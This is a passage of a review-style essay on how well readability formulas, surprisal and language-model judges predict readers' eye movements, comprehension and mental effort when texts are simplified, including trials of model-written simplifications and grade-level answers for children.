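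If a researcher ignored the pairs and correlated the eight FK grades with the eight fixation times, the result would be 0.93, but most of that would come from the difference in subject between dogs and bank mergers. An article about a merger needs long, unfamiliar words whoever writes it, so FK grades can correlate with fixation times just because both vary with the subject. Both versions of an article have the same subject, so subtracting one version's numbers from the other's leaves mostly the effect of the writing.

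In the real data, too, most scores did worse in the paired test than in the unpaired one, and the traditional formulas dropped the most. Some of this drop may occur because two versions of a paragraph differ less than two unrelated paragraphs do, and because subtracting one noisy average from another adds noise. Both effects lower a correlation. But a few measures did about equally well in both tests, so these effects are unlikely to explain the whole drop.

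The right test depends on how the score will be used. A librarian choosing between an article about a dog and one about a merger can reasonably use a score that reflects the subject. A teacher who asks a model to simplify the merger article needs to know whether the new version is easier than the original, which the paired test measures.

### Which scores followed the eyes

The table gives results for single sentences from the November 2025 version of Gruteke Klein and colleagues' paper, which used data from 611 readers. The reading measure is the number of fixations per word, which goes up when readers skip fewer words or look at a word again. The correlations are printed without signs.

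| Kind of score | Correlation with the change in fixations per word |
|---|---|
| Traditional formulas | Coleman-Liau 0.41, Dale-Chall 0.36, Flesch Reading Ease 0.28, ARI 0.18, Flesch-Kincaid 0.13, Gunning Fog 0.11 |
| School products | TextEvaluator 0.04, Lexile 0.01 |
| Trained systems | CML2RI 0.27, CARES 0.26, SBERT 0.22, CAREC 0.21 |
| Prompted models | Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.19, GPT-5 0.18, Claude Sonnet 4 0.14, Gemini 2.0 Flash 0.14, Llama 3.3 0.14, GPT-4o 0.12 |
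| Properties of words | length 0.48, surprisal 0.47, frequency 0.40, entropy 0.34 |
| Memory-related measures | idea density 0.05, integration cost 0.04, embedding depth 0.02 |

With 790 pairs of sentences, a correlation below about 0.07 could easily be due to chance. The correlations for Lexile and the Educational Testing Service's TextEvaluator were both below that. Lexile's makers designed it for longer texts, but for whole paragraphs its correlation was still only 0.07.

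Word length alone, at 0.48, predicted eye movements much better than the ARI, at 0.18. The ARI combines word length with sentence length, so adding sentence length made the prediction much worse. The formula's weights partly explain this. It adds 0.5 grades for each word per sentence and 4.71 for each character per word. Simplification shortened the average sentence by 3.9 words, which lowers the ARI by about 2 grades, and the average word by 0.19 characters, which lowers it by only 0.9. The ARI therefore mainly reflects the shorter sentences, which had little to do with how smoothly people read each word. The Flesch-Kincaid formula has the same problem. In the Coleman-Liau formula, word length has much more influence than sentence length, which probably explains why it does best of the six.

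The four trained systems all used data from people. CML2RI was trained on language learners' scores on cloze tests, and SBERT on the teachers' comparisons in the CLEAR corpus. CARES was trained on readers' reports of which of two texts they had read faster. It still predicts eye movements no better than CML2RI, perhaps because people are bad at noticing how fast they read.

Gruteke Klein and colleagues gave the prompted models four different prompts. Two asked for a school grade from 1 to 12 and two for a score from 1 to 100, with or without advice to consider things such as vocabulary and sentence structure. These are the lowest and highest correlations over the four prompts, again for sentences:

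| Model | Fixation time | Skip rate | Regression rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.19–0.24 | 0.03–0.05 | 0.02–0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.17–0.26 | 0.03–0.09 | 0.00–0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.16–0.21 | 0.00–0.05 | 0.00–0.04 |

These three models' ratings were weakly related to fixation time and almost unrelated to skipping or regressions. When a sentence's Flesch-Kincaid grade fell, the ratings tended to fall too, with correlations of 0.5 to 0.6, but their correlations with the change in surprisal were all 0.0. The models may have learned from human writing about readability that shorter sentences are easier.

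This result casts some doubt on model judges such as the one that rated MagicSchool's passages, but it doesn't show that their grades are wrong. The prompts asked which grade a text was appropriate for, or how difficult it was to read and understand, and a model could correctly judge an idea too hard for a ten-year-old even if adults' eyes move smoothly over the words. Rating two versions of one sentence also requires much finer distinctions than sorting passages from third grade to twelfth. All three models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better, although the study found no sign that scoring methods had improved between 1948 and 2025.

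### Surprisal

Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is, given the words before it. A language model estimates the word's probability in that context, and the surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability:

surprisal = −log₂(probability of the word in its context)

If a model gives "envelope" a probability of 1/4 as the last word of "She put the letter in the envelope", the word's surprisal is 2 bits. If the last word is instead "soup", with a probability of 1/4,096, its surprisal is 12 bits. Most readers would hesitate at "soup", even though it is a short, common word and gives the sentence a lower FK grade than the three-syllable "envelope" does.

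A text's surprisal is the average surprisal of its words. Simplifying the news articles lowered it from 5.01 bits to 4.77. Across all the eye measures, surprisal tended to be the best predictor of the change in reading. Its advantage was clearest for regressions, which nearly every readability score failed to predict. It was not the best in every test, however. For the length of the first fixation in whole paragraphs, for example, surprisal scored 0.19 and the Flesch-Kincaid formula scored 0.23.

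The other properties of words overlap with surprisal. Frequency is how common a word is regardless of context, and entropy is how uncertain the model is about the next word before seeing it. A closely related measure scores each word from the words on both sides, much like the cloze tests behind the Flesch-Kincaid formula. Its correlation with fixations per word was surprisingly low, at 0.15. People reading a sentence for the first time see only what comes before a word, which may be why surprisal fits them better.

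The memory-related measures are more relevant to cognitive load. Idea density is the share of words that usually introduce new information, such as verbs and adjectives. Integration cost depends on how far apart grammatically linked words are, and embedding depth on how many unfinished links a reader has to keep track of. None of them predicted much. Working memory may still matter in reading, because these measures mostly describe grammar. Even idea density only counts ideas and doesn't measure whether a reader must combine them. The need to combine ideas makes the geometry explanation of the Moon's phases harder than the calendar one.

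Gruteke Klein and colleagues recommend wider use of surprisal as a readability measure. It needs no human ratings, and a small, free model is enough. They mainly used Pythia 70M and also tried 31 other models. Surprisal from models that predict text better correlates somewhat less with readers' fixation times. Based on the study's trend lines, switching from Pythia 70M to the strongest model tested would lower the correlation by about 0.25 in the unpaired test and 0.11 in the paired one.

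The evidence for surprisal is good but limited. A correlation of 0.47 means that surprisal accounts for only 22 percent of the variation in how much simplification helped, compared with about 2 percent for the FK grade. No measure could be expected to account for all of it, since readers vary and even an average over a hundred people is noisy. Surprisal also doesn't naturally correspond to school grades, so a teacher can't tell from a score of 4.77 bits who should read a text.

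Surprisal can give odd results on other texts too. In a collection of paired sentences from Wikipedia and Simple English Wikipedia, the simple versions are shorter and use more common words, but their surprisal is slightly higher, at 5.98 bits against 5.91. An earlier study found that in about half of the pairs, the sentences are mismatched or the simple version is no simpler. Gruteke Klein and colleagues suggest that this may explain the result, which is plausible, but only a test with readers could confirm it.

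Surprisal would also be open to the same misuse as the FK grade if developers optimized text for it. A repeated sentence is very easy to predict the second time, so a program rewarded for low surprisal could reach its target by repeating itself.

### Adults reading the news

Every reader in the study was an adult, and the native speakers' average age was 23. Children have smaller vocabularies and are still learning to recognise words, so a measure that predicts adults' eye movements may predict children's better or worse. Gruteke Klein and colleagues call for data from children, since many readability scores are meant for them. Among the adults, the results were similar for native and non-native speakers, and for people reading normally and people searching for an answer.

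The texts are all English news articles from one website, where people simplified them by judgement. The language models in the study rated texts but didn't write any, so the results might not hold for simplifications written by models. For instance, models choose probable words by design, so surprisal might be low in all of their versions and do little to separate good ones from bad.

Eye movements are ambiguous as well. People may dwell on a word because it is hard or because the story has become interesting. Averages per word also ignore the length of the text. The simplified paragraphs were 19 percent shorter, which saves readers time even if no single word gets easier, but the cuts may also remove something worth knowing.

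People can read a text smoothly without understanding it. To find out whether a model's simplified text helps people understand, researchers have to ask them questions, as they did in the trial described in the next section.

### Steering stories by predicted reading times

If eye movements are a better guide to ease than a formula, a program could use them to guide a model's writing. Säuberli and colleagues, whose method appeared briefly among the steering systems above, combined two models. Llama 3.2, with three billion parameters, wrote the stories. A smaller gaze model had learned from recordings of 107 native speakers to predict first-pass reading time, which is how long the eyes stay on a word before leaving it for the first time. At each step, a program took the eight likeliest continuations of the story and rescored them:

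total score = language model's score + gaze weight × predicted reading time

A negative weight favours continuations with shorter predicted reading times, and a positive weight favours those with longer ones. Suppose two continuations have scores of −3.0 and −3.4 from the language model and predicted reading times of 0.5 and 0.1 on the gaze model's scale. With a weight of 0, the first ranks higher. With a weight of −2, adding the weighted reading times to the scores gives totals of −4.0 and −3.6, so the second ranks higher. Weights above 3 or below −3 tended to make the stories repetitive.

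The researchers made three versions of six stories, with weights of −2, 0 and 2. One story was about a woman who always finishes second. In the version for quick reading, she "had come in second place", while in the one for slow reading she was "the perpetual bridesmaid, the perpetual runner-up". Each of the 24 readers read every story in one version, and their first-pass times per word were as follows:

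| Readers | No steering | Steered towards quick reading | Steered towards slow reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 90 ms | 11 ms less | 30 ms more |
| Non-native speakers | 130 ms | 13 ms less | 48 ms more |

Steering towards quick reading cut reading time per word by 10 to 13 percent, while steering towards slow reading increased it by about 35 percent. Säuberli and colleagues point out that a writer can always make a text harder, but even the simplest text takes some effort to read. The unsteered stories were also fairly easy already, so there may have been little left to simplify.

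Steering hardly affected how interesting readers found the stories. Non-native speakers thought the slow versions less natural, possibly because they contained more unfamiliar words.

Each extra character in a word added about 21 milliseconds for native speakers and 27 for non-native speakers. Once the researchers allowed for word length and for how many people know each word, the reduction in reading time from steering toward quick reading fell to less than one millisecond in both groups. A clear effect remained only in the slow versions for non-native speakers, at 8 milliseconds. The gaze model had apparently learned little beyond word length and familiarity. It explained 35.5 percent of the variation in reading times in its test data, compared with 31.4 percent for a simple equation using word length and frequency, so a program that simply chose short, familiar words might have done nearly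 as well.

The study provides little evidence about comprehension or beginners. Readers answered one question per story, mainly as an attention check, and got 94 percent right. The non-native speakers rated their own English at C1 or C2, which is far above the level of most people who need simplified texts.

First-pass time also leaves out rereading. It counts only the time before the eyes first leave a word, so it misses the time a reader spends going back to work out what "both" refers to. A story could therefore get a good score even if readers had to read half of its sentences twice. Säuberli and colleagues tried a measure that includes some of this rereading, but their gaze model was much worse at predicting it.

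## A randomized trial of comprehension and mental effort

Researchers can test comprehension by giving some people the original text and others a simplified version, then asking everyone the same questions. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) reports a large trial of this kind at Google. The simplified texts raised scores by about four percentage points, and people found the questions easier to answer. But most of the gain came from one subject area, and the evidence about mental effort comes from a single question.

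### Refining a prompt 824 times

The simplifier was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a fast Google model that is now long out of date. Its job was to make a text easier without losing anything. Ardila and Kakarmath (2025), in *Making complex text understandable*, distinguish this from summarizing, which may drop information, and explaining, which may add some. Other Gemini models improved its prompt in a loop:

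1. The simplifier rewrote a set of 123 texts, which averaged 62 words.
2. One model judge rated how readable each version was, from 1 to 10.
3. A second judge split each original into separate claims and looked for each claim in the rewrite. It also looked for claims that the rewrite had added.
4. Another model studied the results and proposed a better prompt for the next round.

The second judge gave error points according to how serious a mistake was. Adding a false claim cost 4 points, leaving out a whole claim 2, and losing a detail 1. Each prompt then received an overall score:

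prompt score = average readability − average error points ÷ 10

After 824 rounds the scores had stopped improving. The researchers chose one of the best prompts by hand and added four examples.

They set the error points by their own judgement, and the formula penalizes errors lightly. It divides the points by ten, so a false claim lowers the score by only 0.4. A prompt that made texts one point more readable would score higher even if it added two false claims to every text.

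Guidroz and colleagues tested the simplifier on people, using new texts, and the question writers did not see the simplified versions. The evaluation would have been circular if they had reported the judges' scores as their result.

### Thirty-one texts and six groups

The trial used 31 excerpts in six subjects: biomedical research, biology, law, finance, literature and philosophy, and aerospace and computing. Each excerpt had two multiple-choice questions with five options. The excerpts were short because, in an earlier pilot, people given long texts seemed to search for the answers instead of reading. The researchers had also tried asking for written answers, but many were too brief to score.

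Each participant read the texts for one subject. The researchers excluded anyone who had an educational background in that subject or didn't use English as a primary language. They randomly assigned the rest to read the original, the simplified version or both. Only half of the groups could see the text while answering questions.

The paper gives the number of participants as 4,563, but the counts in its tables add up to 4,813, which also fits the 49,582 answers. The main results compare the original and simplified versions when people could still see the text:

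| Measure | Gain from simplified text | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, all subjects | 3.9 points | 1.6 to 6.3 |
| Correct answers, biomedical texts | 14.6 points | 8.7 to 20.6 |
| Confidence, on a scale from −2 to 2 | 0.24 | 0.21 to 0.27 |
| Ease, on a scale from −2 to 2 | 0.33 | 0.28 to 0.38 |

Simplification raised overall accuracy from 44.3 to 48.2 percent. Guessing would give 20 percent, so both groups did rather badly, perhaps because paid survey participants have a reason to hurry. When people could not reread the text, scores fell by up to about nine points, but simplification still raised them by about four.

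The biomedical texts account for about 2.4 of the 3.9 points. The gains were 5.5 points in finance, 3.8 in aerospace and computing, and 3.5 in law. By a rough estimate, the gains in law and in aerospace and computing could easily be due to chance, and the one in finance is borderline, although Ardila and Kakarmath call all three significant. Each subject had about a sixth of the participants, so its interval should be about √6 times as wide as the overall one, or nearly 6 points each way. The biomedical interval is that wide.

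Neither paper lists a gain for biology or for literature and philosophy. If the overall figure averages all participants, scores in those two subjects must have fallen by about two points on average. That drop could also be due to chance.

The small number of texts also limits the results. The estimates for these 31 excerpts are precise because thousands of people took part, but the biomedical result comes from only five passages and ten questions.

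### What the simplifier changed

Accuracy rose by 38, 28 and 28 points on three of the biomedical questions, all of which depend on a technical term. These three questions account for about two thirds of the total gain over the ten questions.

The largest gain was on a question about a lung disease that combines fibrosis and emphysema. The right answer is that lung tissue is destroyed and "scarring develops". The original passage uses only the word "fibrosis", while the simplified one explains that fibrosis is scarring. For the second question, the simplified text explains "metabolic processes" as the ways the body uses energy, and the right answer mentions how the liver uses energy. For the third, "locomotor stimulation" becomes "movement", and the right answer is about how much mice moved.

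Defining a term helps someone who doesn't know it. But a person could answer these questions correctly by matching words, particularly with the text still on the screen. The questions therefore show that the simplifier made the vocabulary easier, but provide much less evidence about whether it made the ideas easier to combine.

The lung passage contains such an idea. Emphysema tends to enlarge the lungs and fibrosis tends to shrink them, so in patients with both, lung volume can look normal although the lungs work badly. To understand this, a reader has to combine the two opposite effects. The simplified version explains the volume only by "both obstructive and restrictive problems", with no description of how either kind affects lung size. It has 115 words, compared with 90 in the original, and most of the extra words are definitions.

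The simplified version also contains a mistake. The original calls the disease "increasingly recognized", which may only mean that doctors diagnose it more often, but the simplified version says it is "becoming more common". Ardila and Kakarmath use this passage to show how well the system works. Another simplified passage presents a cancer treatment's 9 percent response rate in solid tumors as its success rate "overall". The questions for these passages covered other points, so a reader could believe both errors and still get full marks.

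The simplifier had no target reader. Among the participants, 26 percent had a high school diploma and no college credit, and 11 percent had a graduate or professional degree, but everyone who received a simplified text in a given subject got the same one. The trial therefore tested simplification but not audience calibration. Testing calibration would require asking for versions for different readers and checking whether each version suited its intended readers better than the other versions did.

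### One question about ease

Guidroz and colleagues describe their measure of cognitive load as a simplified NASA Task Load Index. After each text, people rated how easy or difficult it had been to answer the two questions, "based on your understanding of the text". The average gain of 0.33 is equivalent to one person in three moving up a step, for example from "somewhat easy" to "very easy".

This rating mixes several things, because an answer can be easy to find when one of the options repeats a word from the text, or seem easy when the reader has misunderstood but feels sure. In biology and in literature and philosophy, readers of the simplified texts were significantly more confident but did not clearly answer more questions correctly. Guidroz and colleagues conclude that confidence is a poor substitute for measuring comprehension, and the same is true of ease. Readers also gave the rating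 at the end, so it can't show how hard they had worked while reading.

The full NASA index, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988, has six ratings: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well people think they did. Researchers either average the ratings or weight them by how much each mattered to the task. Suppose a reader rates one text 70 out of 100 for mental demand, 60 for effort and 20 for frustration, and rates another 40, 60 and 50. The three ratings average 50 for both texts, but the first text made the reader think and the second annoyed them, a difference that a single question would miss.

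Other measures don't depend on a reader's memory. In a secondary task, the reader presses a key whenever a tone sounds. People tend to respond more slowly when the text takes up more of their working memory. If a child took 450 milliseconds to respond during the calendar explanation of the Moon's phases and 600 during the geometry, the geometry would apparently be using more working memory. The timing of the slow responses could also show which sentence caused the trouble. A reader's pupils widen slightly with mental effort, so a camera can track effort without interrupting the reading.

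| Measure | What it can separate | What it can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| One rating of ease | Tasks that felt easier from tasks that felt harder | The text from the questions |
| Six NASA ratings | Mental demand from time pressure or frustration | A difficult subject from poor writing |
| Separate ratings of the subject and the explanation | A difficult subject from poor writing, if the reader can tell | The two causes, for a beginner who can't tell |
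| Secondary task | Harder moments from easier ones during reading | Load from the text and load from doing two tasks |
| Pupil size | Harder moments from easier ones during reading | Effort from excitement or changes in light |

An experiment can distinguish intrinsic from extraneous load, which no device can do by itself. If a researcher changes only the wording of the geometry explanation, so that it refers to "the sunny half" and "our half", and responses to the tone get faster, the original wording was causing extraneous load. Researchers also need to test comprehension alongside any of these measures, because a child who has given up on the text may respond to the tone very quickly.

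### Readers who know the subject

Even a perfect measure of load would give different results for different readers of the same text. Some of the best-known evidence comes from two experiments that Danielle McNamara, Walter Kintsch and two other researchers published in 1996. The experiments varied a text's coherence, which is how easily a reader can connect its ideas.

In the first experiment, junior high school students read one of three versions of a biology text. They then recalled it, answered written questions and sorted key words into groups. Students did better with a version that made its overall structure clear and explained more.

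The second experiment used four versions of a text, which differed in whether links between neighbouring sentences and links to the overall theme were explicit or left to the reader. Students who knew little about the topic learned more from the coherent text. But those who knew more did better with the least coherent text on tasks that required real understanding, such as drawing inferences and solving problems. McNamara and her colleagues argued that the gaps made these students use what they knew, whereas an easier text let them read passively.

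For example, the adapter removed "by" from "by growing new bark" in the earlier school reader's sentence about the burned tree. A gardener could still tell how the tree heals, and might remember it better for having worked it out, but a child who has never thought about bark might not make the connection.

Long, Wilson and colleagues (2006) point out in *Assessing Text Representations With Recognition* that the data don't clearly support the theory. On measures of deeper understanding, these experiments and another study, published by McNamara and Kintsch in 1996, produced three patterns. Sometimes coherence had no effect. Sometimes knowledgeable readers did better with the less coherent text, while other readers did equally well with both. The two groups benefited from opposite versions only some of the time.

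Long and colleagues had 108 students read summaries of *Star Trek* episodes that varied in coherence. The more coherent versions explained who the characters were and what terms such as "warp drive" meant. The less coherent ones might call the same man "Geordi", "LaForge" and "the chief engineer" without making clear that these were one person. Afterwards, students judged whether they had read particular sentences before and, if so, whether they remembered reading them or just knew that they had. The effect of coherence on whether students remembered reading a sentence depended on how much they knew about *Star Trek*. This supports the idea that readers' knowledge changes how a text affects them, although recognizing a sentence is a much weaker test of comprehension than explaining it.

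A linking word such as "because" helps a child only if the child can understand the reason that follows it. In a later study of fourth graders, McNamara and her colleagues found that adding such cohesion cues without adding explanations was unlikely to help young readers much with difficult texts.

### When help gets in the way

Cognitive load theory predicts a similar pattern for teaching. A worked solution spares a beginner from holding many steps in mind, but someone who already knows the procedure still has to read the steps and fit them to what they know, which adds load. Researchers call this the expertise reversal effect, in which help that benefits beginners does less for people who know more and can even hold them back. A lung specialist would have the same trouble with Google's simplified passage because it includes an explanation of emphysema.

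A 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier and two other researchers combined 60 studies of the effect, with almost 6,000 participants. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* reports the results as d values, which express the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. Beginners learned more with a lot of support than with little (d = 0.505), while advanced learners learned more with little support (d = −0.428). If scores follow a bell curve, an average beginner given a lot of support would do better than about 69 percent of beginners given little. An average advanced learner given a lot of support would do better than only about 33 percent of advanced learners given little.

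These effects are medium-sized in both directions, and together they are a strong reason not to give everyone the same version. But the effects were strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities, and the meta-analysis included few primary school studies. It also covers many kinds of teaching support, so it doesn't show that simplified prose in particular harms knowledgeable readers.

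Rey and Fischer (2013), in *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations*, observed that no one had yet tested the effect by creating expertise in an experiment. Researchers had compared people who already differed in expertise, and those who know more about a subject may also be more able or more interested in it. Training randomly chosen people before the lesson avoids this problem.

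### Can models control load as well as vocabulary?

Models can adjust vocabulary and sentence length for a described reader. There is much less evidence that they can adjust the mental effort a text requires, mainly because researchers have measured features of the text rather than readers' effort.

*GenAI-Powered Text Personalization* (2025) comes closest to testing the theory about cohesion and knowledge. Four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ChatGPT 4, each rewrote ten science texts for four imaginary readers. The average FK grades followed the descriptions:

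| Imaginary reader | FK grade |
|---|---|
| Skilled reader who knows the subject | 17.0 |
| Skilled reader who is new to it | 10.6 |
| Weaker reader who knows the subject | 9.8 |
| Weaker reader who is new to it | 8.5 |

The texts for the skilled, knowledgeable reader were more cohesive than those for the two readers new to the subject, who would need the connections most. In a second experiment, the researchers gave a model more guidance, including documents about how people understand texts, and cohesion then suited the readers better. This suggests that the first failure was partly due to inadequate instructions. But the researchers judged success by whether knowledgeable readers got less cohesive texts, and the mixed results that Long and colleagues describe make that standard questionable. A follow-up, *Natural Language Processing as a Scalable Method for Evaluating Educational Text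 Personalization* (2025), added history texts but still used imaginary readers.

Brisk Teaching, a browser extension that teachers use, had a similar problem. *Simplifying Middle-Grade Texts Using AI Extensions*, an April 2026 conference paper, examined 150 eighth-grade texts that the extension had rewritten for grades 6 and 4. At each step down, the words became more concrete and more like those that children learn early. Sentences also had fewer words before the main verb, which probably helps. But the texts repeated and referred back to earlier ideas less often, so readers would have to make more of the connections themselves. This is a likely source of extra mental effort, but the study had no readers and so didn't measure it.

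Models may also add to a reader's work when no one asks them to simplify. Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite 496 news articles in its own words. They used a model trained on eye-tracking data to predict how long people would look at each word. The rewrites averaged 496 words instead of 511, and the predicted reading time fell from 117.1 to 115.6 seconds. But the predicted time per word rose from 229.9 to 233.4 milliseconds, probably because GPT-5.6 Terra chose longer and rarer words.

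That difference of 3.5 milliseconds is much smaller than the prediction model's usual error of about 15 milliseconds for a single text. Averaging over hundreds of articles removes random errors, but the model was trained on data from people reading human writing, so its predictions for machine writing might be consistently wrong. The words in the rewritten articles were also easier to predict from context. A publisher using average surprisal as a readability score would therefore have rated those articles as easier, while the predicted reading times suggest that each word takes slightly more effort.

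*Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) compared surprisal estimates from different layers of language models, the successive stages in which a model processes text. The estimates that best matched people's reading times came from different layers depending on the size of the readers' vocabularies. A developer who picks the estimate that works best for skilled readers may therefore choose the wrong one for weaker readers.

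Other researchers estimate load directly from text, but some of them define the problem away. *Streaming, Fast and Slow* (2025), about adjusting how quickly a chatbot's words appear, uses "readability" and "cognitive load" interchangeably. Under a definition like that, a formula would give the two explanations of the Moon's phases almost the same load. *Precision Proactivity* (2025) keeps the two apart. It estimates the load on people who work with AI and finds that its score for extraneous load correlates moderately with readability measures. It interprets this as a sign that the score captures something more than difficult wording. It may do so, but a poor measure of difficult wording would also correlate only moderately with better ones. To tell which it is, researchers would have to compare the score with something like a secondary task. (*Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*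 (2026) sounds relevant but is about how cluttered prompts affect the models themselves.)

None of these studies asked a model to reduce the number of ideas a reader must combine, or the density of ideas in a text, and then measured the effect on readers. Models may already be able to do this, since an instruction such as "introduce one new relation at a time" is easy to write and current models are far better than those in Google's trial. Without a test on readers, though, a claim in a model's output that the text is less demanding is no better evidence than the same claim from a human author.

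One possible shortcut is to simulate the readers. *Hierarchical Resource Rationality Explains Human Reading Behavior* (2026) describes a computer model of a reader with limited memory. People who knew more about a subject recalled 45 percent of a text's ideas, compared with 47 percent for the simulated readers. For those who knew less, the figures were 34 and 31 percent. The researchers represent knowledge as a threshold for how relevant an idea must be before the simulated reader stores it. They don't need a separate setting for coherence, because the ideas in a coherent text are already more relevant to one another. A program like this could screen drafts for readers with different amounts of knowledge, if it also predicts recall for texts written by language models.

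Simulated readers are much less useful when no one has fitted them to data from people. *Evaluating Adaptive Personalization of Educational Readings with Simulated Learners* (2026) calculates what a learner takes in with an equation that includes a term for how clear the text is. The researchers chose the term's weight to reflect theory and did not fit it to data from students. Clearer readings will therefore help the simulated students because of how the equation is written, whether or not they would help real students.

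## Writing for children of different ages

A model that writes for children has to choose which ideas to use and explain, as well as which words. *Classroom AI* (January 2026) trained six models to answer the same questions for different readers, from first and second graders to adults. The models became much better at writing short, easy sentences on request. Nobody knows whether children understand the answers, because only adults judged them.

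### Six models and seven formulas

The researchers collected questions on 54 subjects and had LLaMA 3.1 answer each one 54 times. The prompts combined six readers, from a first grader to a college student, with nine limits on sentence length, from 4 words to 20. A program then labelled each answer with a level from 1 (grades 1–2) to 6 (adult), using seven readability formulas in three groups. Here is how it would label an answer with invented scores:

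| What the group mainly measures | Level from each formula | Group's vote |
|---|---|---|
| Words missing from a list of easy ones | Dale-Chall 3, Spache 2 | 2 |
| Length of sentences and words | Flesch Reading Ease 3, Flesch-Kincaid 2, Coleman-Liau 4 | 2 |
| Words with many syllables | Linsear Write 1, Gunning Fog 3 | 1 |

When the formulas in a group give different levels, the program uses the lowest one for that group. If at least two groups have the same level, that level becomes the label. Otherwise, the program takes the middle level. Choosing the lowest level within each group tends to make hard answers look easy. This answer gets a 2, for grades 3–4, although four of the seven formulas rate it as harder.

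The label also doesn't depend on the reader named in the prompt. An answer written for a tenth grader in four-word sentences could end up among the examples for third graders, regardless of how much background knowledge it requires.

The researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, on the answers at each level, using nearly 1.3 million answers in total. They compared these models with the original GPT-4o mini, which only had a prompt naming the level. The table shows hit rates for two of the four sets of test questions, one of school questions from the relevant grades and one of real Google searches.

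| Requested level | School questions, prompt only | School questions, trained | Google searches, prompt only | Google searches, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grades 1–2 | 8% | 66% | 0.3% | 47% |
| Grades 3–4 | 17% | 67% | 5% | 62% |
| Grades 5–6 | 37% | 53% | 25% | 58% |
| Grades 7–9 | 54% | 59% | 50% | 59% |
| Grades 10–12 | 47% | 65% | 36% | 49% |
| Adult | 22% | 43% | 18% | 34% |

Across all four sets, training raised the hit rate by an average of 36 percentage points. The gain was 57 points for grades 1–2 but only 9 for grades 7–9, where the prompt already worked fairly well.

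The evaluation is circular, since the same seven formulas labelled the training answers and scored the new ones. The trained models also did better on an eighth formula, the ARI, which the researchers had kept out of training. But the ARI measures word and sentence length, so it is hardly an independent check. The results do show that training can teach a model a writing style that prompts rarely produced. All the prompted models in the comparison are from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may not need the training.

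The trained models answered multiple-choice science questions about as accurately as the original model, so they had evidently lost little scientific knowledge. But a model can pick the right option and still give a misleading explanation in six-word sentences. People also rated the written answers for what the paper calls accuracy, on a scale from completely irrelevant to answering the question, so a relevant but false answer could get a high rating.

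### Adults guessing what children understand

The 208 raters reported in the paper were 108 English speakers from South Korea, the United States and England, and 100 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk (120 according to another part of the paper). All had finished high school, and most were university students. They didn't need experience teaching children.

In one task, the first group saw six answers to the same question and matched each to a different level. Their order had a Kendall's tau of 0.76 with the intended one, so they put about 88 percent of the pairs in the right order. This is strong agreement, but the raters could have achieved it by comparing sentence lengths. It also shows only that the first-grade answer looked easier than the other five, and all six could have been too hard for the children they were meant for.

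In the other task, raters guessed whether students in a given grade would understand an answer. One rater praised the clarity of an explanation of the "LLC sublayer", a technical part of computer networking, but gave it the lowest score because young pupils "will struggle with the concept itself". The researchers agree that their method doesn't fully deal with conceptual difficulty, and give organizational culture as another idea that young children may not understand however simple the wording.

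The paper is less careful elsewhere, where it describes the six models as having different "worldviews" and compares the differences to human cognitive development. The evidence is mostly differences in wording, such as "air" in place of "atmosphere". A child who knows the word "air" still has to learn that air scatters blue light more than red to understand the colour of the sky.

On the same survey, GPT-4o ordered the answers almost as well as the people did, with a tau of 0.72. This result adds little evidence, because GPT-4o may have relied on the same surface features. Models also don't simulate pupils reliably. *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (2025) tested prompts that told models to answer as an average student in a particular grade. No combination of model and prompt matched real students across all grades and subjects.

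### One answer for first and second graders

*EduAdapt* (Naeem, El Mekki and Abdul-Mageed, 2025) tested nine other models on science questions for grades 1 to 12 and published some of the answers. One question for grades 1–2 was "What should you avoid to stay healthy?" Mistral Small listed five things, each followed by a sentence or two of advice: too much junk food, not washing your hands, not getting enough sleep, not exercising and not listening to your body.

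Most of the words are easy. Only "especially", "exercising" and "listening" have more than two syllables, and the FK grade is about 3 or 4, depending on whether the headings count as sentences. That is somewhat high for a first grader but well within Achieve the Core's range for grades 2–3.

The structure is harder than the words. The answer lists things to avoid, and four of the five headings begin with "Not", so a child has to combine two negatives to work out that washing is good. She also has to remember what the list is for when she reaches "Not exercising", or the heading will look like advice. In Pascual-Leone's theory of working memory, a seven-year-old can hold about three units, which doesn't leave much room for this. The sentences after the headings give the advice directly, so a child who skips the headings may have no trouble.

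The answer also assumes some knowledge of germs. It tells the child to wash her hands before eating because this stops germs from making her sick. To understand this reason, she needs to know what the answer leaves out, which is that germs are too small to see, can be on hands that look clean, and can travel from her hands to her food and into her mouth. In the 1996 experiments on coherence, readers who knew little about a topic learned more when the text made such connections explicit. Those readers were older than seven, but a younger child is unlikely to be better at working out missing connections. She can still follow the instruction without understanding it, which may be enough for hand washing.

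Other parts are probably less of a problem. Some six-year-olds may take "listening to your body" literally, but the next sentence explains that they should tell a grown-up if they feel sick or hurt. The advice to sleep for 9 to 12 hours is abstract for a child who can't yet work out how long she has slept. A bedtime would be more useful, though her parents probably choose that anyway.

A model judge gave the answer 7 out of 10 for vocabulary, 4 for concepts and 3 for correctness. Scoring vocabulary and concepts separately is a good idea, but these scores aren't very informative. The judge compared the answer with a reference answer, "Avoid touching people who are sick", and the low score for correctness probably reflects the fact that Mistral gave different, though sensible, advice about sleep and food.

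Some of the reference questions don't suit young children either. A model wrote the questions from Wikipedia articles and rated them itself. Naeem and colleagues kept only those that scored at least 8 out of 10 on every criterion, including suitability for the grade. One question that passed for grades 1–2 asks what the Ely Limestone preserves. The answer, "It preserves fossils", is only three words long, but few six-year-olds will know what limestone is. Three reviewers with experience in educational content checked about 1,000 of the questions and answers, and gave those for grades 1–2 the lowest average score, 7.7 out of 10.

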